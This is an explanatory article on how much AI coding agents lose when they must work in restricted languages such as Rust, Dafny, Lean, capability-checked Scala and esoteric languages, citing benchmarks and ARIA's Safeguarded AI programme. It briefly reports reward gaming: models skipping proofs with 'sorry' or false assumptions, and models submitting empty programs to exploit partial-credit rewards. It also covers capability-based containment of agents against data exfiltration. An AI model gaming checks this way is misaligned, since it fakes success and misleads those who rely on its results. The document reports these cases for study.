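# What AI agents lose when they must work in restricted formal languages

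## Restricted languages, the reasons for them, and how a loss is measured

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The program treats some of that output as instructions to run a command, open a file or send a message. It carries them out and feeds the result back to the model, which continues from there. Many people use agents to write software. Agents also write short programs as a step in other work, such as comparing a large set of contracts.

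A restricted language is a formal language whose checker rejects programs that an ordinary language would run. Python, an ordinary language, will start running almost any text that follows its grammar, and mistakes appear later, if at all. Rust, Dafny, Lean and a recent variant of Scala are all restricted languages, to very different degrees. Some AI safety researchers want agents to work in such languages because the guarantee for an accepted program holds whoever wrote it, including an agent that made a mistake or that an attacker has manipulated.

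An agent's performance loss is how much worse its work becomes under the restriction, or how many more resources the work takes. This loss can have several causes. The model may have seen few examples of the language in training. The checker may reject programs that would have run without trouble. Writing a proof takes effort, and so does stating exactly what the proof should establish. These causes need different remedies, since more training data does not fix a badly stated requirement.

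### From type checkers to proofs

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. Most compilers contain a type checker, which sorts values into declared kinds, such as whole numbers or text, and rejects programs that use a value inconsistently with its kind. Some languages also enforce memory safety, which means a program cannot read past the end of a list into whatever data lies next to it, or keep using memory after giving it back to the system. Attackers have long exploited both errors to take over computers.

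None of this settles whether a program does what its user wanted. That requires a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a specification contains the function's name, the types of its inputs and outputs, the preconditions its inputs must meet, and the postconditions its result must meet. A proof formally demonstrates that an implementation satisfies the specification. A verifier is a program that accepts code only if the code comes with such a proof or the verifier can find one. The paper uses "vericoding" to mean having a language model produce verified code from a formal specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a description in English.

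A small function shows how the demands grow. It returns the largest element of a non-empty list of whole numbers. In Python:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Before running this function, Python checks its syntax and little else. A call with an empty list, or one that mixes numbers and words, fails only when the program reaches the offending line. If the programmer types `<` for `>`, the function returns the smallest element instead of the largest, without raising an error.

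In Rust, the same function might read:

```rust
fn largest(xs: &[i32]) -> Option<i32> {
    let mut best = *xs.first()?;
    for &x in xs {
        if x > best { best = x; }
    }
    Some(best)
}
```

The first line declares that the function reads a list of 32-bit whole numbers and returns either a number or nothing. Rust's compiler rejects calls that pass a list of words, and code that uses the result as a plain number without handling the "nothing" case. The `&` marks the list as borrowed, so the compiler rejects any program that discards the list while a borrowed view of it is still in use. But the programmer chose to use the `Option` type. Rust would also have compiled a version that takes `xs[0]` and stops with an error on an empty list, or the version with `<`.

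Dafny, a language designed for verification, does catch that mistake:

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures best in xs
  ensures forall x :: x in xs ==> x <= best
{
  best := xs[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
    invariant best in xs
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> xs[j] <= best
  {
    if xs[i] > best { best := xs[i]; }
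    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line states the precondition that the list has at least one element. The two `ensures` lines state the postconditions that the result comes from the list and that no element is larger than the result. Dafny turns these into logical claims and passes them to an automatic solver. To reason about the loop, the solver uses the `invariant` lines, which state what stays true on every pass. Dafny rejects the version with `<`, and it rejects any call where it cannot prove that the list is non-empty. It also rejects some correct programs. Without the last invariant, the method computes the same results, but the solver can no longer prove the second postcondition, so Dafny rejects the code.

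Lean, which mathematicians use to check proofs, keeps the program and the claim about it apart:

```lean
def largest (first : Int) : List Int → Int
  | [] => first
  | x :: rest => max x (largest first rest)

theorem largest_spec (first : Int) (rest : List Int) :
    largest first rest ∈ first :: rest ∧
    ∀ y ∈ first :: rest, y ≤ largest first rest := by
  sorry
```

The function takes the list as a first element and a remainder, so a caller cannot pass an empty one. The theorem states the same two properties as Dafny's postconditions. The word `sorry` stands in for the missing proof, and Lean flags the theorem as unproved until someone supplies one. A proof by induction would show that both properties hold when the remainder is empty, and that adding one more element preserves them. Dafny's automatic solver does most of this kind of work, while in Lean the author writes out the steps or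 picks tactics, which are small procedures that produce steps.

Bursuc and colleagues gave language models tasks in this form, with holes in place of the code and the proof. A model can skip the proof by leaving `sorry` in place, or by telling Dafny to assume something false, from which anything follows. The researchers' scripts therefore searched each answer for such tricks before counting it as a success. A rule that demands proofs must also forbid the language's own ways of skipping them.

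### What a rule can restrict

"The agent must use Dafny" could mean several things, and the loss depends on which one its author intends.

A rule may cover only the code that the agent delivers. The finished program must pass the checker, but the agent can write it however it likes. It can sketch the algorithm in English, test it in Python and translate it at the end. It can even write a Python program that prints the program in the required language, a technique called metaprogramming. The vericoding benchmark works roughly this way, since the checker is run on the submitted file and the models' preliminary reasoning is unrestricted. Such a rule does little to limit what the agent does along the way, so an agent with full access to a computer could delete the user's files while writing a correct Dafny program.

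A rule may instead cover the agent's actions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that submits snippets of Scala instead of calling its tools directly, for example to read a file or contact a website. A snippet runs only if the compiler accepts it with capture checking switched on. The agent itself need not be a Scala program, and what it delivers to the user can be in any programming language or not be code at all. The restriction applies to every step that touches the outside world, so even a small loss per step could add up over a long task. On the other hand, the snippets are short and resemble one another.

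The most intrusive rules govern the language in which the agent drafts and reasons. For example, a developer could require a model to work out a mathematical argument in Lean from the first line. Constrained decoding enforces a language's rules even more strictly, by blocking each token that would break them as the model writes. Under these rules, the agent can't think in a familiar language and translate afterwards. The loss measured under constrained decoding is therefore a poor guide to the loss for an agent that only has to deliver verified code. Developers who care about the finished product have no obvious reason to impose the harsher rule.

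### Why anyone would impose one

The oldest reason for restricting a language is to rule out a whole class of bugs. A type checker can do this for all inputs before the program runs, whereas a test only tries particular inputs. Rust's checks, for example, exclude most memory errors outside code that a programmer marks as unsafe. The argument applies to human-written code too, but it is stronger for AI agents because they produce more code than human reviewers can read.

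Another reason to restrict an agent's language is to limit what the agent can do, which concerns its conduct as much as the quality of its code. Odersky and colleagues point out that lists of permitted commands are crude, and that people tire of confirmation pop-ups and click through them without reading. Neither defence follows information from one step to the next, so an agent may read a password file in one permitted step and send its contents away in another. Their remedy uses capabilities, program values that each grant permission to do something, such as write to a file. Code without a network capability cannot use the network, and the compiler checks this before anything runs.

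They chose types over full specifications because much of what agents do has no precise specification, and writing one would be impractical. A snippet that passes their checker may still compute the wrong answer, since the types establish only that its operations are permitted.

Requiring proofs has a more ambitious aim, which is to remove the need to trust a program's author. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be very hard. A user who distrusts a model, its developer or both can therefore still accept the model's program if a small, well-understood checker accepts the proof. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, relies on this by having AI search for proofs and keeping the checker small enough to trust. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that the approach can work outside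 the laboratory. Verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. According to Ammann, the obstacle was that the effort of proving rose steeply with the size of the system.

Verification always leaves some things to be trusted. As it scales up, Ammann writes, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people must then understand and audit those. A regulator who receives a proof also needs grounds to believe that it concerns the system in use and not another version.

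### Guaranteed Safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

The most ambitious version of the argument applies proof to the AI system itself and its effects on the world. In May 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues grouped several research efforts under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification as far as the world model is accurate. The Dafny method above is a small-scale version, with the definition of the Dafny language serving as the world model and the `requires` and `ensures` lines as the specification.

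The miniature is easy because people designed the Dafny language and wrote down its rules. Nobody has such rules for a hospital or a power grid. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists safety guaranteed by design among its research areas, acknowledges that verifiable world models are still hard to build.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists verifiable program synthesis, which means extracting part of what a neural network has learned and rewriting it as formally verified code. It observes that this also narrows what the system can do when the system can write out only part of its knowledge as verified code. A physicist who discovers a way to steer a rocket can typically program it, but she typically can't program the image processing she uses to recognise her mother. A system that may act only through verified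 code would lose skills of the second kind. Better training in the language would not restore them, because the difficulty is in saying what the skill consists of.

The British government has funded work on these ideas through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which supports high-risk research. ARIA launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify its output before letting it take effect.

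The programme has since changed course more than once. It had planned to pay for a team to train AI models for its own workflow, but dropped the plan just before applications closed. In a November 2025 interview (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the needed abilities soon. He therefore thought it more likely than not that the programme would have selected no team. The £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for modelling and verification.

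ARIA also cancelled a planned call for a second phase of work on computer-controlled physical systems, in favour of cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA did this because AI had advanced faster than the agency projected and because events had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available.

As of December 2026, the programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann is its director and Dalrymple its technical adviser. ARIA is paying £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In September, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed several of the mathematical theory projects as closed, others as continuing, and a rolling call for cybersecurity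 proposals as open. The programme had aimed for worldwide agreement, but Ammann now thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than it seemed in 2024, and the programme is working on making society more resilient instead.

In these revisions, ARIA based its training budget on the expectation that general-purpose models would become good at formal work without special help, which would reduce the performance loss from restricted languages. But over the same period, it lost confidence that governments and companies would agree to impose the restriction.

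### Measures of the loss

A claim that agents "do worse" in a strict language can refer to at least three quantities.

The gap in success at a fixed budget is the share of tasks the agent solves in the ordinary language minus the share it solves in the restricted one, with the same budget for both. The budget may be measured in attempts, tokens or money, and the choice affects the result.

The token cost ratio is the number of output tokens the agent uses in one language divided by the number it uses in Python on the same problem. It reflects verbosity and extra deliberation, but not whether the answer was right.

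Tokens per success combines the two by dividing all tokens spent, including those spent on failures, by the number of tasks solved. If every try uses *c* tokens and succeeds with probability *p*, an agent that repeats until it succeeds needs 1/*p* tries on average, so tokens per success is *c*/*p*.

In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 90% of tasks in Python, using 1,000 tokens a try, and 80% in a strict language, using 1,500 tokens a try.

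| Invented example | Python | Strict language |
|---|---|---|
| Success per try | 90% | 80% |
| Tokens per try | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Tokens per success | 1,111 | 1,875 |
| Tries within 3,000 tokens | 3 | 2 |
| Success within 3,000 tokens | 99.9% | 96% |

An agent uses 1.5 times as many tokens per try in the strict language as in Python, and 1.69 times as many per success, because more of its tries fail. With 3,000 tokens for each task, the Python agent gets three tries and fails all of them once in a thousand tasks (0.1³). The strict-language agent gets two and fails both 4% of the time (0.2²). The gap in success rates therefore shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 4, but the strict-language agent now fails forty times as often as the Python agent.

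The last row of the table assumes that attempts are independent and that an attempt takes the same number of tokens in each language. Neither assumption is safe. If all the failures came from tasks that the agent can never solve in a given language, the success rates would stay at 90% and 80% however often it tried, and each of those tasks would use up the whole allowance. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, and they also learn from the checker's error messages after failed attempts. On most tasks, Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts and passed the errors back after each failure. Their success rates are therefore for a fixed number of attempts, and an attempt may take many more tokens in one language than in another.

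The other assumption is that the agent can tell when it has failed. A verifier detects failure automatically, but in Python the agent needs good tests to know when to try again. Suppose the invented agent has no Python tests, while the strict language's verifier settles whether an answer is correct. In Python it submits its first attempt and is right 90% of the time. In the strict language its success rate per try is lower, but it reaches 96% because it can retry after a rejection.

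Counting tokens misses some of the overhead, such as the verifier's running time and the hours people spend writing specifications. When a developer accepts any of this overhead for the sake of safety, it is part of what AI researchers call a safety tax.

### Tested code and proved code

Suppose an agent writes the Python function above but sets `best = 0` at the start instead of `best = xs[0]`. The function gives the right answer for every list that contains a positive number, but for the list −4, −2 it returns 0, which is not in the list. If the tests contain only positive numbers, the benchmark records a success. In Dafny, the benchmark records the same mistake as a failure, because the verifier cannot prove that `best` is in the list before the loop begins.

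The model made the same mistake in both languages and got a lower score in the stricter one. Part of a measured gap can therefore come from errors that went undetected in the ordinary language. In the invented example, if one in ten of the Python programs that pass their tests hides a bug of this kind, only 81% of the Python programs are correct. That is almost the same as the strict language's 80%, provided its specifications are sound. Tests can miss such bugs for years in real software. Bursuc and colleagues cite a security hole that remained in Bash, a standard Unix program for entering commands, for 25 years.

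A raw comparison can also overstate the loss. An agent that writes a correct function but cannot complete the proof fails at vericoding, even though the function would satisfy a Python user. Such failures are common. Bursuc and colleagues tested 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found that they wrote implementations easily but struggled with the proofs. The score is lower here because the task also requires a proof, so it isn't evidence that the model programs badly in the language.

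Proofs also differ in what they establish. Dafny's whole numbers have no upper limit. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, uses the fixed-size numbers of a real machine, so a proof that a program adds two numbers correctly must also show that the sum fits in the space available. In either language, a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may itself be flawed. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of verified solutions by hand, they found that about 9% of the specifications were so weak that a program could satisfy them without doing the intended job. Another 15% were poor translations from another language.

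To isolate the loss caused by the language itself, an experimenter has to hold the product constant. One way is to run the same hidden tests on programs in both languages and ignore any additional guarantee. This is simpler when the rule covers actions, because the outcome of a task does not depend on the language of the steps. Odersky and colleagues gave an agent the same airline and retail customer-service tasks with ordinary tool calls and with type-checked Scala, and scored both by whether the agent solved the customer's problem. When the rule demands proofs, no ordinary Python program is an equivalent product, so the fair comparison is with Python plus the testing, review and later repair needed to reach a similar level of confidence. That combined effort is much harder to measure than a success rate.

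## Languages the model has seldom seen

Part of an agent's loss in a restricted language comes from scarce training data, and would disappear if its model had been trained on that language as much as on Python. The loss from strict rules would remain, because following them takes work even for an expert.

Experimenters can separate the two because a rare language need not be strict, nor a common one lax:

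| | Lax | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Common in training data | Python, JavaScript | Java |
| Rare in training data | Lua, Elixir, Brainfuck | OCaml, Dafny, Lean |

Lua has no strict checker, so a strict checker can't be the cause of a poor score there. Models have seen plenty of Java, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain a poor score in that language. Rust is strict and falls between the two rows.

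*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten of the 619 languages in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, make up over 90% of it. JavaScript accounts for 17%, Python for 3.6%, Lua for 0.5% and Fortran for 0.07%. In pretraining, models learn from such collections by predicting the next token. In post-training, developers tune the models on selected examples and on exercises that a program marks automatically. Popular languages have the advantage here too, because writing good exercises takes expertise that is hard to find for rare languages.

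### Esoteric languages

Programmers invent esoteric languages as jokes or puzzles, so there is little code in them and no commercial reason to train a model on them. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) tests models on five of them. The five include Befunge-98, whose programs are grids of characters that the computer reads in any of four directions, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. They also include Shakespeare, whose programs are plays in which characters do arithmetic by insulting and flattering each other, and Unlambda, whose programs consist only of functions applied to functions.

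The fifth language, Brainfuck, has eight one-character commands. They act on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The commands `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, and brackets repeat whatever is between them until the current cell is zero. This program adds the second cell to the first:

```
>[-<+>]<
```

Almost any text with matching brackets is a valid Brainfuck program, so the language has practically no checker. To add numbers already stored in two cells, a program moves to the second cell, then repeatedly subtracts one from it and adds one to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding two numbers that a user types is much harder. The input "12" arrives as the character codes for "1" and "2", which the program must convert into a number, and a sum above 255 does not fit in one cell.

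The benchmark has 80 problems, from echoing a line of text to classical algorithms, and a program must pass six tests to count as a solution. Sharma and Chopra tested five models, and the best solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. Leading models also score 85–95% on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short Python exercises. In the esoteric languages, no model scored above 11.2%, and none solved a problem outside the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised these scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

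Scarce data does not explain the whole gap, since an expert human programmer would also do much worse in Brainfuck than in Python. Sharma and Chopra describe the benchmark as hard by construction, and they consider the exotic syntax a more important reason than the lack of examples. In an appendix, they nevertheless argue that scarcity accounts for most of the gap. They point out that models have solved olympiad mathematics and open research problems and do well in moderately rare languages such as Rust, and conclude that difficulty alone does not push scores close to zero. This does not address the difficulty of the notation, since those are hard problems in familiar notation and the benchmark consists of mostly simple problems in very awkward notation. Sharma and Chopra concede in the appendix that proving the cause would take a controlled experiment, with an invented language and varying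 amounts of training in it.

The benchmark's figures also fit the scarcity explanation poorly. On GitHub, 684,596 projects are labeled Python, 2,028 Brainfuck, 125 Whitespace and 86 Befunge-98. Befunge-98 is rarer than Whitespace by this count, yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. The kinds of error also differ between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs ran, but many of those printed the wrong answer. In the other three languages, 70–100% of its attempts failed before running.

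### The same problems with files and an interpreter

A follow-up study in June 2026, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra), reported very different scores on the same problems. It tested six agents, each with a file folder and an interpreter, which runs code in the language. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in order and could run its drafts any number of times. It had three attempts per problem and learned only how many hidden tests each submission passed. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

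Over the four remaining languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. Two of the models appear in both studies:

| Problems solved | GPT-5.4, best prompting method | GPT-5.4 as agent | Kimi K2.5, best prompting method | Kimi K2.5 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
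| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 had little more training data in these languages in June than in March, so its earlier scores did not measure a fixed gap in its abilities. Some of the change may be an artefact of different Whitespace rules. The interpreter in the first study rejected any program containing a visible character, whereas the agents in the second were told that such characters are ignored. Kimi's figures also need some caution because the paper's appendix lists the model as "kimi-k2-thinking", an earlier release.

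A chance to retry explains only part of the improvement. In the first study, GPT-5.4 had already scored best when it received the interpreter's output for up to five rounds. Sharma and colleagues also varied the number of interpreter runs per problem, from three to unlimited. Opus 4.6 solved more Brainfuck and Befunge-98 problems when allowed more runs, while Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom at every setting.

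Scores in familiar languages would not have predicted this spread. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks from Python projects, all six agents score between 73% and 80%, and Kimi K2.5 is less than three points behind Opus 4.6.

### Writing Brainfuck by way of Python

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it by hand, though nothing in their instructions suggested this.

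Opus 4.6 began by hand. Its programs for the first three problems, which print or echo text, were between 5 and 115 characters long. The fourth problem asks for the sum of two integers, and a handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a Python library for producing Brainfuck. A much-simplified version of such a library might begin:

```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
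        self.code = ""
        self.at = 0                      # the cell we are on

    def goto(self, cell):
        step = cell - self.at
        self.code += ">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step
        self.at = cell

    def add_into(self, src, dst):        # dst += src; src becomes 0
        self.goto(src); self.code += "[-"
        self.goto(dst); self.code += "+"
        self.goto(src); self.code += "]"
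```

From the first cell (number 0), `add_into(7, 2)` produces `>>>>>>>[-<<<<<+>>>>>]`. Python keeps track of the current cell, so the author no longer has to count arrows. Opus's library also reserved cells for named purposes and stored long numbers one decimal digit per cell. With these pieces, Opus could write the addition in Python much as a person would describe it, run the Python program to generate the Brainfuck, and test the result in the interpreter. When a test failed, Opus corrected the Python and generated the Brainfuck again. The program that passed all six hidden tests was 24,500 characters long. Later problems took less work because the library already existed.

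When Sharma and colleagues then forbade the technique, Opus 4.6's score fell from 64 to 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4's fell from 79 to 29. This may overstate the contribution of metaprogramming, because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' command line, which also has other uses, such as running scripts that test a draft on many inputs. Generators written in languages other than Python also worked. Opus solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77 with generators in JavaScript, and they solved 55 and 79 with generators in Rust.

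Together, these results and the earlier benchmark divide GPT-5.4's performance loss in Brainfuck into stages. The model solved 6% of the problems when it answered with text and saw up to five rounds of output, 36% when it worked as an agent but had to write Brainfuck directly, and 99% when it could also use another language. The two studies differ in other details, so these stages are approximate.

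Weaker agents did not simply lack the strategy. The researchers first gave three of them a written summary of it, then gave them both the summary and a library of helper code taken mainly from Opus's work. The library contained no solutions to the benchmark problems.

| Problems solved out of 80 | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
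| Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Brainfuck, Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Befunge-98, Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Befunge-98, Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone changed little, but with the library, Sonnet matched Opus's own score in Brainfuck. A developer who imposes an unfamiliar language could therefore recover much of the loss by having a strong agent write the helper code once, although Haiku could not use the library.

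The loss from an unfamiliar language therefore depends heavily on whether the agent may draft in another one. GPT-5.4 solved one fewer problem out of 80 under a rule that covered only the finished program, even in Brainfuck. It solved 51 fewer when the rule also governed how it worked. If the rule is meant to let a checker guarantee something about the program, drafting in Python does no harm. If it is meant to let people read the code, 24,500 characters of generated Brainfuck would defeat that purpose. If it restricts the agent's actions, running Python is an action that the rule must either permit or contain.

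Metaprogramming may help less in Dafny or Lean than in Brainfuck. Much of the difficulty of Brainfuck is bookkeeping, which a Python program can handle. Dafny already has named variables and ordinary arithmetic, and a Python program can print a loop invariant only if the agent has worked it out first.

### Rust, Scala and Elixir

Comparisons among languages that people use for real work show smaller losses. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) gave 24 openly available models the same programming-contest problems in 12 languages. They used problems from February to May 2025 to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers. On average, the models solved 48% of the problems in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, roughly 33–39% in a middle group that included Rust, JavaScript and Go, and less than 29% in Scala.

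These averages hide very large differences between models:

| First answer correct | Python | JavaScript | Java | Rust | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 71.1% | 70.5% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 64.6% | 67.8% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 10.8% | 40.8% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

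GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did as well in Rust as in Python, so Rust's strict compiler did not measurably lower its success rate on these tasks, though the model may still have used more tokens. In Scala, the same model's success rate fell by 17 points, but DeepSeek-R1's fell by only four. Neither Scala's rarity nor its rules can fully explain these drops, since both models used the same language. Models will have seen even less of the newer variant of Scala with capture checking.

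OpenReasoning-Nemotron is the clearest case of a loss that comes from post-training. It solved 64% of the problems in Python but 11% in JavaScript. Neither scarce examples nor strict rules explain this gap well, because JavaScript is a lax language and has the largest share of The Stack v2 among the languages that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues list. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of explicit training in several languages, and suspect that training in step-by-step reasoning generally relies too much on Python.

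Some failures may have little to do with how well a model knows a language. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 29% in TypeScript and 6% in JavaScript, but TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with type declarations added, so a model that can write one can surely write the other. The tests required every program to read its input as plain text in a fixed format, and Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that models may fail because of the format rather than the problem. Their study also left out commercial models such as Claude and Gemini.

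A programmer writing on HackerNoon, a technology publishing site, tested small or older commercial models on 100 problems that LeetCode, a programming practice site, had published between October 2025 and February 2026. The programmer submitted each model's answers to LeetCode's automatic judge.

| Problems solved out of 100 | Python | Java | Rust | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 35 |
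| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 82 | 77 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84 | 93 | 78 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 93 | 94 | 80 | 63 |
| Grok Code Fast | 73 | 65 | 65 | 30 |

Four of the five models lost between 15 and 43 points in Elixir but at most 13 in Rust, even though Rust's compiler is among the strictest in wide use and Elixir leaves most type errors until the program runs. GitHub holds about 26.5 million public projects in Python, 1 million in Rust and 120,000 in Elixir. This suggests that having few examples does more harm than having a strict compiler, and that a million projects may be enough for a model to learn a language fairly well.

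The HackerNoon article judges none of the losses in Rust statistically significant, but it applies one average threshold to all models. The smallest significant difference depends on the scores themselves. For two languages with an average success rate *p*, each tested on *N* problems, it is

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*).

For GPT-5 mini in Python and Rust, *p* is 0.865 and *N* is 100, which gives a threshold of about 9.5 points. The model's 13-point drop exceeds that, so its loss in Rust is probably real.

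The large losses in Elixir may also arise because its programs cannot change a list in place, which many contest algorithms do thousands of times. The article did not separate wrong answers from programs that ran too slowly. Gemini 3 Flash lost only one point in Elixir, which suggests that a well-trained model can overcome both this restriction and limited exposure to the language. However, it was also the only model released after some of the test problems, so it may have seen those before.

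### Why Elixir came first in another benchmark

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent, seems to show the opposite. It tested more than 30 models on 3,920 problems in 20 languages, and the models did best in Elixir. Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems and 40.3% of the Python ones. Of the Elixir problems, 97.5% were solved by at least one model, the highest figure for any language. José Valim, who created Elixir, discussed the result in a February 2026 post, *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*.

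Each language in AutoCodeBench has its own set of problems, so a higher score in one language may only mean that its problems are easier. Tencent's filtering makes this likely. To remove easy problems, the researchers had a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, attempt each problem ten times and discarded those it solved every time. A model that writes poor Elixir will fail even simple Elixir problems, which then stay in the benchmark. A commenter on Hacker News raised this point and quoted the paper's remark that the filter lowers scores in popular languages.

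The filter removed 25.1% of the Python problems. If Opus 4 would have solved all of them, restoring them would raise its Python score to 0.251 + 0.749 × 0.403, or about 55%. The filter could therefore explain at most about 15 of the 40 points between Python and Elixir, assuming it removed no Elixir problems.

Translation may explain some of the rest. Chou and colleagues produced the Elixir problems by having a model translate Python ones, and kept only those whose translated solution ran correctly. This filter probably removed problems that were hard to express in Elixir. Translation does not always lead to high scores, though. The Rust problems were translated from C++, and Opus 4 did slightly worse on them than on the C++ set.

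The LeetCode comparison is better evidence about the languages because every model was given the same problems in each language. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 82% in Elixir and 37% in Python on Tencent's problems, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, scored 35% in Elixir and 50% in Python on LeetCode's. Sonnet 4.5 is unlikely to be that much worse at Elixir than Sonnet 4, so the choice of problems more likely explains the reversal.

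### Practice instead of more examples

Developers can't simply collect more code in a rare language, and repeating the existing code helps little. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues cite earlier work in which showing a model rare languages more often during pretraining brought small gains, and further tuning on the same code brought almost none.

The Agnostics method has the model practise through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring program checks only what a solution prints for a given input, so the same exercises work in any language. For example, an exercise to write a Python function that identifies non-prime numbers becomes an exercise to write a program that reads a number and prints "True" or "False". To add a language, a developer writes a few lines that specify how to install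 it and run a program, sometimes with a paragraph of advice about common mistakes. For OCaml and Fortran, this took about an hour each.

For each exercise the model writes 32 programs. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and the training then compares it with the rest of its group. If *R* is the program's reward, its advantage is

*A* = (*R* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

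If 2 of the 32 programs pass, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so each passing program has an advantage of about +3.9 and each failing one about −0.26. Training therefore strongly reinforces the rare successes and slightly discourages the failures. If all 32 fail, no program is better than the others and the model learns nothing from that exercise. The model must therefore succeed occasionally at the start, but a very low success rate is enough. In Fortran, the untrained model passed on only 0.09% of its attempts.

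The researchers also considered giving partial credit, for instance to programs that ran without errors but printed the wrong answer. The models tended to exploit this, in some cases by submitting empty programs.

They trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on about 5,400 contest problems, separately for each language, and tested it on different ones:

| First answer correct | Before training | After training |
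|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% | 23% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% |
| R | 10% | 15% |
| OCaml | 1% | 7% |
| Fortran | 0% | 15% |

Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger commercial model from 2025, scored 6% in both OCaml and Fortran on the same test. Tuning the small model on Fortran solutions written by Sonnet 4 worked less well than practice, and the model scored only 3%. Two even smaller models gained nothing from practice on these problems, which may have been too difficult for them.

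After training, the model made fewer elementary mistakes in OCaml. The share of its programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logical errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because they are easier to notice in a program that is otherwise sound. OCaml has a strict type checker, but about a third of the programs still had syntax errors, so much of the remaining loss was due to unfamiliarity, which more practice might have reduced.

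The same kind of training could work for Dafny or Lean, where a verifier can check the answers. The exercises would need formal specifications, which are harder to produce than pairs of inputs and outputs.

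## Strict compilers and type checkers

Strict rules may add tokens and time even if they leave an agent's success rate unchanged. The agent has to write more than it would in Python, and must sometimes rearrange a sound program until the compiler accepts it.

### What the Rust compiler requires

Static types fix the kind of every value before a program runs. Python accepts any whole number as a position in a list, but Rust requires a separate type of number for positions. Its compiler rejects a program that uses an ordinary 32-bit number there until the programmer converts it.

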